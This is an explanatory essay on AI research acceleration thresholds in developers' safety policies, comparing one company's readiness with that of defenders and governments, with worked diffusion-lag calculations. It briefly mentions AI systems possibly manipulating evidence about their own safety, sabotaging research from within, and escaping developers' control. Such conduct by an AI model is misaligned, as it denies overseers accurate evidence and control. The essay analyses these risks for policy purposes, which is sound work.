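# One Developer's Readiness and the World's Readiness in AI Research Acceleration Thresholds

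## What is an AI research acceleration threshold, and who has to be ready for it?

An AI research acceleration threshold is a level of AI-driven speedup in AI research at which a company's safety policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards. Several of the largest AI developers have written one into their policies because their models now do much of the work of developing the next models. Most of the safeguards cover how well the company guards its own models, monitors them and tests them before release. But the company's discoveries tend to spread as rivals catch up and people make copies, so software maintainers, health agencies and governments end up dealing with abilities they had no part in building. A company can therefore be well prepared for its own models while almost everyone else is badly prepared for their effects.

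### Automated AI R&D

Building a leading model takes engineering (writing code, setting up computing systems, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). In automated AI R&D, AI systems do a large share of both.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the change from inside the company that develops the Claude models. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, and the faster version must still pass the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

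There is less evidence about research itself. In one trial, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the performance lost to weak supervision in about a week, while the agents recovered 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. At Anthropic, people still make most of the decisions about which problems to work on. If AI systems took over those decisions too, a model could design and train its own successor, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

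### Safety frameworks and the acceleration threshold

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

The frameworks mostly follow an if-then pattern. The company names a capability that would make severe harm possible, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, and tests its models for it, typically during training and before and after release. If a model comes close, the company tightens its protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and restricts what users can get out of it. Nine of the twelve frameworks also set conditions for holding back a release, and eight for halting development, in case the safeguards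 are not ready in time. Six of the twelve, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon, cover AI research as a capability to watch.

AI research is an unusual item on that list because faster experiments don't directly hurt anyone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, includes it out of concern that automated AI research could make all the other listed threats develop very quickly. Anthropic treats the threshold as met, roughly, when its models could replace its entire research staff or when AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. The safeguards it plans for that point include research into much stronger security, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and a published risk report that at least one outside expert reviews. Anthropic describes its roadmap for such plans as a list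 of public goals rather than hard commitments.

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double pace fits in two such years of progress, for an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) extends this reasoning to researchers' labour. Finding better algorithms requires both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute does not speed up, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain, so algorithmic progress at two to three times the old rate implies researchers working four to nine times as fast. Easy ideas also run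 out sooner at the higher pace, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times, though Cotra calls the number very uncertain.

By late 2026 Anthropic was close to its threshold and possibly past it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a small team's 11 weeks with the company's internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently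 meet" its threshold, and Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks it already has. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", according to Fortune (2026), and aims for an automated researcher by March 2028. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, but fail about three quarters of the harder coding tasks in one area, the software that runs finished models. Agents are further from completing whole research projects. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

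### Why speed counts as a danger

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, distinguishes two ways automated AI R&D could add to risk. It could make dangers that would have come anyway arrive sooner, and it could leave people overseeing less of the work that produces them.

The earlier arrival of a dangerous ability matters even if the danger itself is no greater, because defenders have less time to prepare. Suppose a dangerous hacking ability would appear in two years at the normal pace of AI research, and defenders need eighteen months to prepare. They would be ready six months early. If AI research runs twice as fast but their preparations do not, the ability appears after one year, six months before they are ready.

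That example assumes that defence does not speed up too, but it might. AI can find software flaws for defenders as well as for attackers, and some people hope that automated research will produce a breakthrough in AI safety. But parts of defence move at a human pace. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and that the bottleneck then moved from finding flaws to repairing them. The problem may be worse in biology. IFP points to models that can design working viral genomes, and worries that in some fields nobody can develop or deploy a defence in time. If so, faster AI research would leave defenders even less time.

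Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, use the term "adaptation lag" for the problem of safety measures and governance falling behind quickly changing capabilities. Their paper came out of a workshop of 20 experts from several countries, and it separates two thresholds that company policies tend to combine. The first is reached when AI agents do most of a company's research and engineering. The second is reached when agents could improve to catastrophic capabilities quickly, within a year for example, with little computing power and little human help. The recommendations for the first threshold concern the company's own operations. It should understand how its systems are trained and be able to detect agents misusing its computers. The recommendations for the second also involve people outside the company. It should tell its government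 promptly about catastrophic risks that emerge from accelerated research, and should keep thieves from taking its software. Clymer and colleagues treat the thresholds as deadlines because most of the safety practices they recommend need more than two years of preparation.

A dramatic speedup is not certain. IFP notes that, as of August 2026, independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration across the field. IFP also notes that full automation might only keep progress at its current pace as further gains become harder to find. If so, the deadline is later than the more alarmed forecasts suggest, but the same preparations are needed.

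### Developer readiness and ecosystem readiness

Developer readiness is how well one company can secure, monitor, align and safely release its own models. Weight security comes first, because anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its protections. Monitoring means recording and checking what AI agents and staff do inside the company, a goal Anthropic describes as "eyes on everything". Alignment tests check for signs that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. These tests get harder as automation advances, because AI systems may produce much of the evidence about their own safety, and Anthropic acknowledges that they might manipulate it. Release safeguards for publicly available models include filters that block dangerous requests, access rules for trusted users, and teams who try to break the filters before outsiders do.

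A company can do all four of these things itself, measure how well it has done them and publish the results. This largely explains why companies' policies concentrate on them.

Ecosystem readiness is how well rivals, downstream users, defenders and governments can cope with a capability once it spreads. It has more owners and fewer agreed tests. Its main parts are:

- The safeguards of rival developers. If another company reaches the same capability with weaker filters, people who want to misuse it will go there.
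- The handling of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A user who runs the model privately can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.
- Defences in software and biology, from the speed at which hospitals install security updates to the supply of countermeasures against an engineered virus.
- State capacity, meaning whether governments can see a dangerous capability coming and act on it. IFP considers American policymakers poorly equipped to measure or forecast the pace of AI research, and wants Congress to give the federal government's AI testing centre, CAISI, at least $84 million a year.

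The models that accelerate AI research are the ones companies use internally, and governments' capacity to deal with them has a particular gap. When Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the American and British institutes tested models only before public release and had no mechanism for tracking those used internally.

Capabilities can also spread without anyone stealing weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which copies some of the original's abilities. Even good weight security doesn't prevent this, because the copier needs only the model's outputs.

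The two kinds of readiness overlap at several points. Strong security for model weights protects the company and gives everyone else more time. How much security developers need also depends partly on what governments and rivals have agreed among themselves, because Anthropic would base the requirement on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime.

### How the two can come apart

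Alder is an imaginary company whose AI agents have doubled the speed of its research. It crosses its acceleration threshold and passes every internal test. Nobody has stolen its weights, its monitors cover all of its agents, and its alignment tests find nothing alarming. One of its new models is extremely good at breaking into hospital software, but Alder's filters keep customers from using it for that.

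Nine months later, a smaller developer uses its own research and some distillation from Alder's model to build and release an open-weight model with the same hacking ability. Within days, somebody posts a free version with the safeguards removed. The hospitals' suppliers started work when Alder announced its model, and they need fourteen months to repair their products.

The nine months are the diffusion lag, the time between one developer first having a capability and that capability becoming available outside the developer's safeguards. The following five months are the exposure window, when anyone can use the capability and the defences are not yet in place. Alder's tests were accurate, but they measured nothing that would have predicted those five months. Testing ecosystem readiness would have required estimating how soon others were likely to catch up and how long the repairs would take.

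The opposite mismatch is also possible. A careless company might let someone steal the weights of a model whose only dangerous skill is exploiting flaws that suppliers have already fixed and customers have patched. The company's developer readiness would be poor, but the theft would do little damage.

Alder's case also shows the difference between absolute risk, which is all the risk a developer's systems pose whatever others do, and marginal risk, which is the risk they add to what other developers' systems already pose. When the free copy appears, the absolute risk of Alder's model stays the same, but its marginal risk drops sharply because an attacker can use the copy instead. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to bring the absolute risk of its models down to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. It then dropped that promise, arguing that if one careful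 developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

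## Whose readiness do the developers' own policies test?

Since Anthropic dropped its promise about absolute risk, its safety framework has separated what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026. Its central table has a row for each dangerous capability, with one column for the company's plan and another for industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plan whatever its rivals do, but it won't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if they don't.

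The row on automated R&D covers AI systems that could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because AI systems are probably strongest there and partly because their abilities there are easier to assess. Although the row is about dangers to the world, nearly everything Anthropic measures or plans concerns its own models, staff and computers. The policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly follow the same pattern.

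### Anthropic's triggers

Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if it determines that either of these is true:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- AI capabilities overall are improving twice as fast as before, or Anthropic expects them to. It compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace that held for at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must point towards still faster progress.

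The doubling refers to results, so Anthropic's example requires an 81-fold gain in a year when a nine-fold gain would be normal. Anthropic (2026) reworded this trigger in April because readers could take the old text to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity.

Anthropic asks what caused a speedup because one driven by AI could lead to further speedups. The cause matters less to people outside the company. If a developer doubled its pace by buying more chips and hiring more staff, the makers of hospital software would lose as much preparation time as if AI had caused the doubling, but the threshold would not apply.

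A July revision tied the trigger more closely to the pace of progress that outsiders experience. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but good ideas had become so hard to find that overall progress was no faster than before. New capabilities would still arrive at the old pace, so defenders would have as much time as before. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

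Neither trigger depends on how fast anyone outside the company can prepare. In the earlier example, a hacking ability is two years away at the normal pace, and defenders need eighteen months to prepare. They will be late if research runs more than a third faster than normal, since 24 months divided by 1.33 is 18. If they needed only six months, they could cope with a fourfold speedup. A threshold based on outside readiness would therefore differ from one danger to the next, but Anthropic uses a factor of two for all of them.

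### The company column and the industry column

Anthropic's plans for this threshold are about running the company safely. They include logging all critical development work and having outsiders review its risk reports. Anthropic also wants its internal testers to get better at finding ways around its filters than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. In April it announced that it had launched the ambitious security projects it calls "moonshots".

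In the row on novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic also plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack, draft recommendations for detecting and responding to one early, and share them with policymakers. That would directly help other people prepare. The company's plan for automated R&D contains nothing equivalent, even though Anthropic includes that capability because it could quickly bring on all the other threats.

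Anthropic uses the industry-wide recommendations to guide its public policy work, and outsiders can use its published risk reports in their own planning. But Anthropic can pass every test in its plan even if outsiders have done no planning.

The industry-wide column is more demanding. At the automated R&D threshold, Anthropic thinks every leading developer should be able to make a strong argument for three claims. The first is that nobody, even with the backing of a top state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its model weights. The second is that malicious insiders, explicitly including chief executives, would not become significantly more likely to cause one either. The third is that the models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own.

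This would extend developer readiness to more companies, which would benefit everyone else. A health ministry still would not learn from it whether the ministry could handle an engineered virus. A developer could in principle argue that catastrophe is unlikely because outside defences are strong, but the measures Anthropic expects such arguments to rely on are all internal, such as monitoring, compartmentalization and resistance to misuse.

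One part of the column, the security of model weights, does depend on the outside world. Anthropic suggests roughly level four of the five security levels defined by the think tank RAND, but the exact requirement depends on which plausible attackers remain outside a credible safety regime. Companies inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats.

Suppose Alder and a state-backed foreign rival both join a regime of this kind, so neither has to protect its weights from the other. If the rival leaves, Alder has to defend itself against a state, and its security may become inadequate even though Alder has changed nothing. To know whether its security is adequate, Alder has to assess how other developers behave and whether anyone can hold them to their promises. This assessment is a small part of ecosystem readiness, and it covers potential thieves but not potential victims.

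Anthropic's explanation of the danger has changed more than its safeguards have. It added an AI research threshold in October 2024, worried that rapid advances could outpace "our ability to evaluate and address emerging risks". The changelog leaves unclear whether "our" refers to Anthropic or humanity. By May 2025 the company was clearer about the lower of its two AI research levels at the time, the automation of entry-level research. At that level it worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging its work from within, and considered the theft of model weights largely irrelevant. The 2026 policy puts threats to international security first and recommends protection against well-resourced thieves. Over two years Anthropic's stated concern has shifted towards risks to the wider world, but the plan it can carry out alone still covers only what it controls.

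### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats AI self-improvement as one of three dangerous capabilities, alongside biological and chemical weapons and hacking. Each has a High and a Critical level.

A model reaches High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by a research agent with superhuman ability or by a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. In OpenAI's example, the step from its o1 model to o3 would take four weeks.

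OpenAI explains its High and Critical levels mainly in terms of its own preparations. It wants to have made significant progress on safety research, operations and security by the time it reaches High, so that these are in place at Critical. It fears that its "current oversight practices" would no longer be enough at Critical to find and deal with new risks, including losing control of the AI system.

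The safeguards differ by capability, and only some of them involve preparing anyone else:

| Capability and level | What OpenAI requires of itself | What it would do to prepare others |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before release | Nothing listed |
| Biological and chemical, Critical | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness |
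| Hacking, High | Strong security; safeguards against misuse, and against misaligned models in large-scale internal use | Contribute to cyberdefence policies and tools |
| Hacking, Critical | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Nothing listed |
| Self-improvement, High | Strong security | Nothing listed |
| Self-improvement, Critical | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Nothing listed |

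Self-improvement at High has the shortest list of all. One explanation is that faster research has no direct countermeasure that can be prepared in advance, as vaccines can be for a disease. The harm comes through other capabilities, and OpenAI may expect its safeguards for those capabilities to address it. But that works only if the preparations for biology and hacking can keep up when research accelerates, and OpenAI's framework includes no check on whether they can.

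The Critical indicator, a fivefold speedup, also triggers very late for outsiders. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates that about three years of progress could accumulate first. That is right if "several months" means about seven, since seven months at five times the old pace would produce 35 months of progress. The hacking ability that was two years away would arrive in less than five months, more than a year before defenders were ready for it and possibly before OpenAI had confirmed the speedup. OpenAI could act sooner if it noticed a superhuman research agent, but the framework doesn't define one precisely.

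The essay also objects that OpenAI itself judges whether its models have this capability. In the published safety documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only one of the three capabilities that no outside evaluator had tested. The essay proposes stopping when AI agents succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. This threshold would be easier to verify than a "generational" improvement, but it would still test the model and not the state of outside defences.

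OpenAI can end the halt by specifying safeguards that it considers adequate. Its leadership makes that decision, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a committee of the board. OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, because of the model's hacking ability. Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for its release. The company had to do more work on its own model because of the Critical rating, but the framework did not require it to delay the release until the owners of those systems were ready.

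OpenAI is preparing to go beyond the 2025 framework. In late September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any leading-edge reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). It was working on a framework to codify the practice. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges the company's protections by stage: isolated computers during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse after release. With these changes, OpenAI checks its models earlier, but the checks still apply to its own models.

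OpenAI discusses readiness outside the company in its advice to governments. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments and developers to help defenders repair their systems "before cyber offensive capabilities become widely available". OpenAI describes the present as a defender's window, a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. However, OpenAI has not made any threshold in its framework depend on whether those repairs are made in time.

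### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind presented the third edition of its framework in September 2025, in a post by Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), and updated it in April 2026. The 2025 text has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the first when it has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate, and the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at similar or lower cost. Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection of model weights for the second level than for the first.

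Google DeepMind's reasoning comes closer to ecosystem readiness than OpenAI's does. It worries that a thief could use such a model to develop still more powerful ones, which could affect how well society adapts to powerful AI and governs it. It also acknowledges that some safeguards benefit society much less if other developers don't adopt them, so it recommends them for the whole industry. If Google DeepMind secures a model but three competitors leave equally capable models poorly protected, a thief can steal one of theirs instead.

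Even so, Google DeepMind measures whether its models have reached a capability level and responds by protecting them. Society's ability to adapt is one reason for the rule, but Google DeepMind does not score that ability or use it to raise or lower the level.

### What Anthropic and METR found

Anthropic assesses its own position in risk reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally have the final say on whether the assessment is adequate.

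Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk of catastrophe from automated R&D as very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. That same month, Anthropic wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that a model had reached its AI research threshold, then in an earlier form, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

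METR, which received additional non-public material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low" risk. For instance, METR thought a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence. Outsiders therefore had less reason to rely on the rating, though a weak argument for a very low risk doesn't make the risk high.

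In its next report, in August, Anthropic covered the models it had on July 15. It rated the risk from automated R&D as low and maintained that its models had not reached the threshold, though SiliconANGLE quoted the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. One problem, a news item on Webull explained, was that the company's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning the models did so well that the tests could no longer measure improvement.

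Scores on a newer test, CoBench, still had room to rise. It tests whether a model can find the underlying cause of real problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, reports that Mythos Preview solved 54.8% of the problems, Mythos 5 solved 50.3%, and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 solved 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

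The gap between 62.8% and 85% supports Anthropic's view that its models could not yet replace all its researchers. It is hard to tell how quickly the gap will close. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, so the scores understate how much of the full set the models can solve. Mythos 5 scored below Mythos Preview, although METR (2026) found that it generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, so a difference of a few points on CoBench probably doesn't mean much. Finding the cause of a known problem is only part of research, and in METR's more open-ended test Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

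The judgment on the acceleration trigger was much closer. Anthropic's public report described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used numbers from the confidential version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

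At 1.97 times the normal pace, an ability that was two years away arrives about five days later than it would at double the pace. That difference determines whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, but it has almost no effect on anyone's preparations.

In November, the evaluators concluded in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, as Anthropic had said, but that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its threshold by then. In September, after the August report, Anthropic had again rated the risk as low for its newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, and described the model's effect on the pace of research as "in line with current trends". If the current trend was already close to a doubling, that description was less reassuring than it seemed.

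METR's two judgments are compatible because Anthropic treats the threshold as an early warning. According to Mowshowitz, the company mainly worries about effective scale (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) growing by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion in a single year. At the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's example, a thousandfold gain takes a little over three years and a ten-billionfold gain about ten and a half. Anthropic is therefore mainly worried about three to ten years of progress happening in one year, and it sets its threshold below that range, at two years of progress in one.

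An early warning is useful only to people who receive it and can act on it. Anthropic can respond by tightening security and increasing its monitoring. Mowshowitz doubts that the planned safeguards would be enough even if the company completed all of them. His more basic objection is that capabilities could advance too fast even under perfect control, because the world can only deal with them so quickly. The August report also looked for signs of acceleration in technologies other than AI. One interviewee estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by 10%, and others thought physical bottlenecks were limiting its effect on biotechnology. These estimates help show how soon new threats might appear, but not how soon anyone could counter them.

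### Has AI progress sped up?

The strongest evidence for a speedup comes from a single company. METR based its estimate that progress has doubled in speed largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the models' capabilities were actually improving closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before.

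The evidence across the field is weaker, because METR's figure for all developers is lower, at 1.4, and Epoch AI's benchmarking shows no recent acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case including them would make the estimate a worse guide to real ability.

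Someone outside Anthropic would plan differently depending on which explanation is right. If 1.4 is closer to the truth, the hacking ability that was two years away arrives after about 17 months, and defenders who need 18 months are about a month late. At 1.9, it arrives after less than 13 months, and they are more than five months late. Defenders are unready in both cases, even though neither speed reaches Anthropic's threshold of two.

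The cause of the speedup is uncertain too. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic believed AI had not caused the unusually large jump to Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic requires automation to be a plausible reason for the doubling, disagreement about the cause could delay a finding that the threshold has been crossed without delaying the capabilities themselves.

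Lorica also highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Full automation still looks some way off. In an evaluation completed in September and published in November, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers but probably could not fully automate AI research. Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from tasks with checkable answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

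### What outsiders can learn from a pass

A developer can pass either by showing that its models are below the threshold or by having adequate safeguards in place when they cross it.

If Anthropic's models are below the threshold, AI has probably not yet doubled the pace of progress there. This gives outsiders a rough upper limit on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress, but they can't conclude from it that they have enough time to prepare. That also depends on how close each dangerous ability already was and how long the defence against it takes. An institution that was already behind schedule at the old pace is still behind if Anthropic's models are below the threshold.

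If a company crosses the threshold with good safeguards, outsiders learn that its own models are less likely to be stolen, misused or out of control. The safeguards give outsiders time, particularly if the company is well ahead of everyone else, but outsiders learn little about how long that lead will last.

This focus on the developer's own readiness has spread beyond company policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that safety frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. If lawmakers copy a test that examines one developer at a time, developers may become better prepared without lawmakers learning whether their own agencies are ready.

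Researchers have started to design broader measures. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that capability benchmarks may miss wider consequences of automation, such as whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety research and whether human oversight of AI research can keep pace. They propose metrics to track both. A government could apply the same idea to defence by comparing, for example, how soon AI is expected to gain a hacking ability with how long hospitals take to install security patches.

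It would need trustworthy figures for the speed of research, but the public still can't see much of the evidence behind METR's estimate. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern for a company, but the redactions leave people planning defences with a wide range of possible speeds. In the hacking example, the defenders finish about two weeks early if research moves at 1.3 times the normal pace, and ten months late if it moves at 3 times.

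## How can a well-prepared developer's speedup harm an unprepared world?

The hacking example has so far compared the date when defenders finish with the date when the ability first exists. But defenders have some extra time if the ability exists only inside a well-guarded company, because most attackers can't use it against a hospital until it spreads. That extra time shrinks if AI also speeds up research at rival companies, even if the company that made the discovery never loses control of its own model.

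### Calculating the exposure window

A rough calculation needs three lengths of time, all in months:

- *n* is the delay before defenders get notice, counted from when the capability first exists.
- *D* is how long defenders need after they get notice.
- *L* is the diffusion lag, also counted from when the capability first exists.

Defenders are ready after n + D months and the capability spreads after L months, so:

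exposure window = max(0, n + D − L)

If defenders finish before the capability spreads, the window is zero. All the numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose the developer gives notice immediately (n = 0), defenders need 12 months and the diffusion lag (L) is 9 months, so the exposure window is 3 months. Now suppose AI doubles the speed of research at every developer, while defenders work at their old pace. Rivals catch up in half the time, so L falls to 4.5 months and the window grows to 7.5. To get it back to 3 months, defenders would have to finish in 7.5 months instead of 12, which means working 1.6 times as fast. To close it, they would have to work almost 2.7 times as fast.

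The developer's security could be equally good before and after the speedup. The window grew because rivals got faster and defenders did not.

### Why rivals catch up sooner

Capabilities spread even if nobody steals or copies anything, because training a model to a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips improved and better algorithms needed fewer calculations.

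As costs fall, more developers can afford any given level of performance, and the biggest spenders can reach levels that nobody has reached before. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the biggest spenders to discover most dangerous capabilities first, and smaller developers to follow as the price falls further.

Automated AI R&D would make the price of a given level of AI performance fall faster. Suppose a rival can spend a tenth of what the leader spent on training. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, the rival can afford the same performance after about 25 months. If algorithms improve at twice that pace, it takes less than 13 months. Cheaper chips or a growing budget would shorten both times. Both figures depend on the rival getting each new algorithm as soon as the leader does, which may not happen.

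The lag also depends on the least careful developer that has caught up. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release with open weights.

### What a developer can change

A developer's readiness affects the exposure window only through L and n. It can make L longer by protecting its weights from theft and its outputs from copying, and by releasing the model only behind effective filters. It can make n shorter by telling defenders early. Its internal monitoring and alignment tests guard against other dangers, but they don't help a hospital's suppliers finish their repairs.

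Even L is only partly under the developer's control. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the spread of a capability as a race between several routes, including theft, distillation and rivals' own research, in which the fastest route determines the lag. In the simplest version, each route has a constant chance of succeeding in any month. If these three routes are independent and would each take 27 months on average, the first succeeds after 9 months on average. Perfect protection against theft raises that to 13.5 months, and stopping distillation as well raises it to 27. The developer can't block rivals' research, and if AI doubles the speed of that research, the average drops back to 13.5 months even with theft and distillation blocked.

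Some people argue that governments must make L so long that defences hardly matter, because a single attack with an engineered virus could kill millions. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts the danger but thinks that permanent restrictions would fail, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large enough plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that real nuclear controls have been at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. Even so, those controls have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

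Toner instead proposes making good use of what she calls the adaptation buffer, the limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but attackers can't yet do it. Developers and governments can lengthen this period by delaying the spread of a dangerous capability or by getting better at forecasting it.

In the formula, a good forecast makes n negative, because defenders start work before the capability exists. A three-month head start would close the window in the original example. If everyone's research doubled in speed, defenders would need a 7.5-month head start. Forecasting is also harder when research is moving faster than ever, so defenders may struggle to get the longer head start.

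Early notice helps only if it reaches someone who can use it. Pilz et al. and Clymer et al. both stress the time between a developer telling governments about a dangerous capability and malicious or irresponsible people getting hold of it. That time is L − n. If the lag (L) is nine months and the developer keeps the capability secret for six (n), defenders have three months left, however good the developer's security is.

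Developers can also help shorten D, for example by letting defenders use a new model first. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) looks for ways to measure such help in the case of AI agents. One of its examples is a feature that gives users more information about an agent and more control over how it operates. A company could score well on its own readiness without offering any such help, because the help prepares other people.

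### How much faster can defenders work?

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. It describes adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. D is roughly the time one cycle takes.

AI could greatly help find risks and design responses, but carrying out those responses also takes money, capable institutions and sometimes international agreements. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

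The parts of the work that AI can't speed up make the 1.6-fold target harder to reach. Suppose that defenders spend 8 of their 12 months designing and testing repairs, and the other 4 waiting for approval and installation. If only design and testing can speed up, they have to shrink from 8 months to 3.5, a 2.3-fold speedup. If waiting takes 8 months instead, even instant design and testing would leave a window of 3.5 months.

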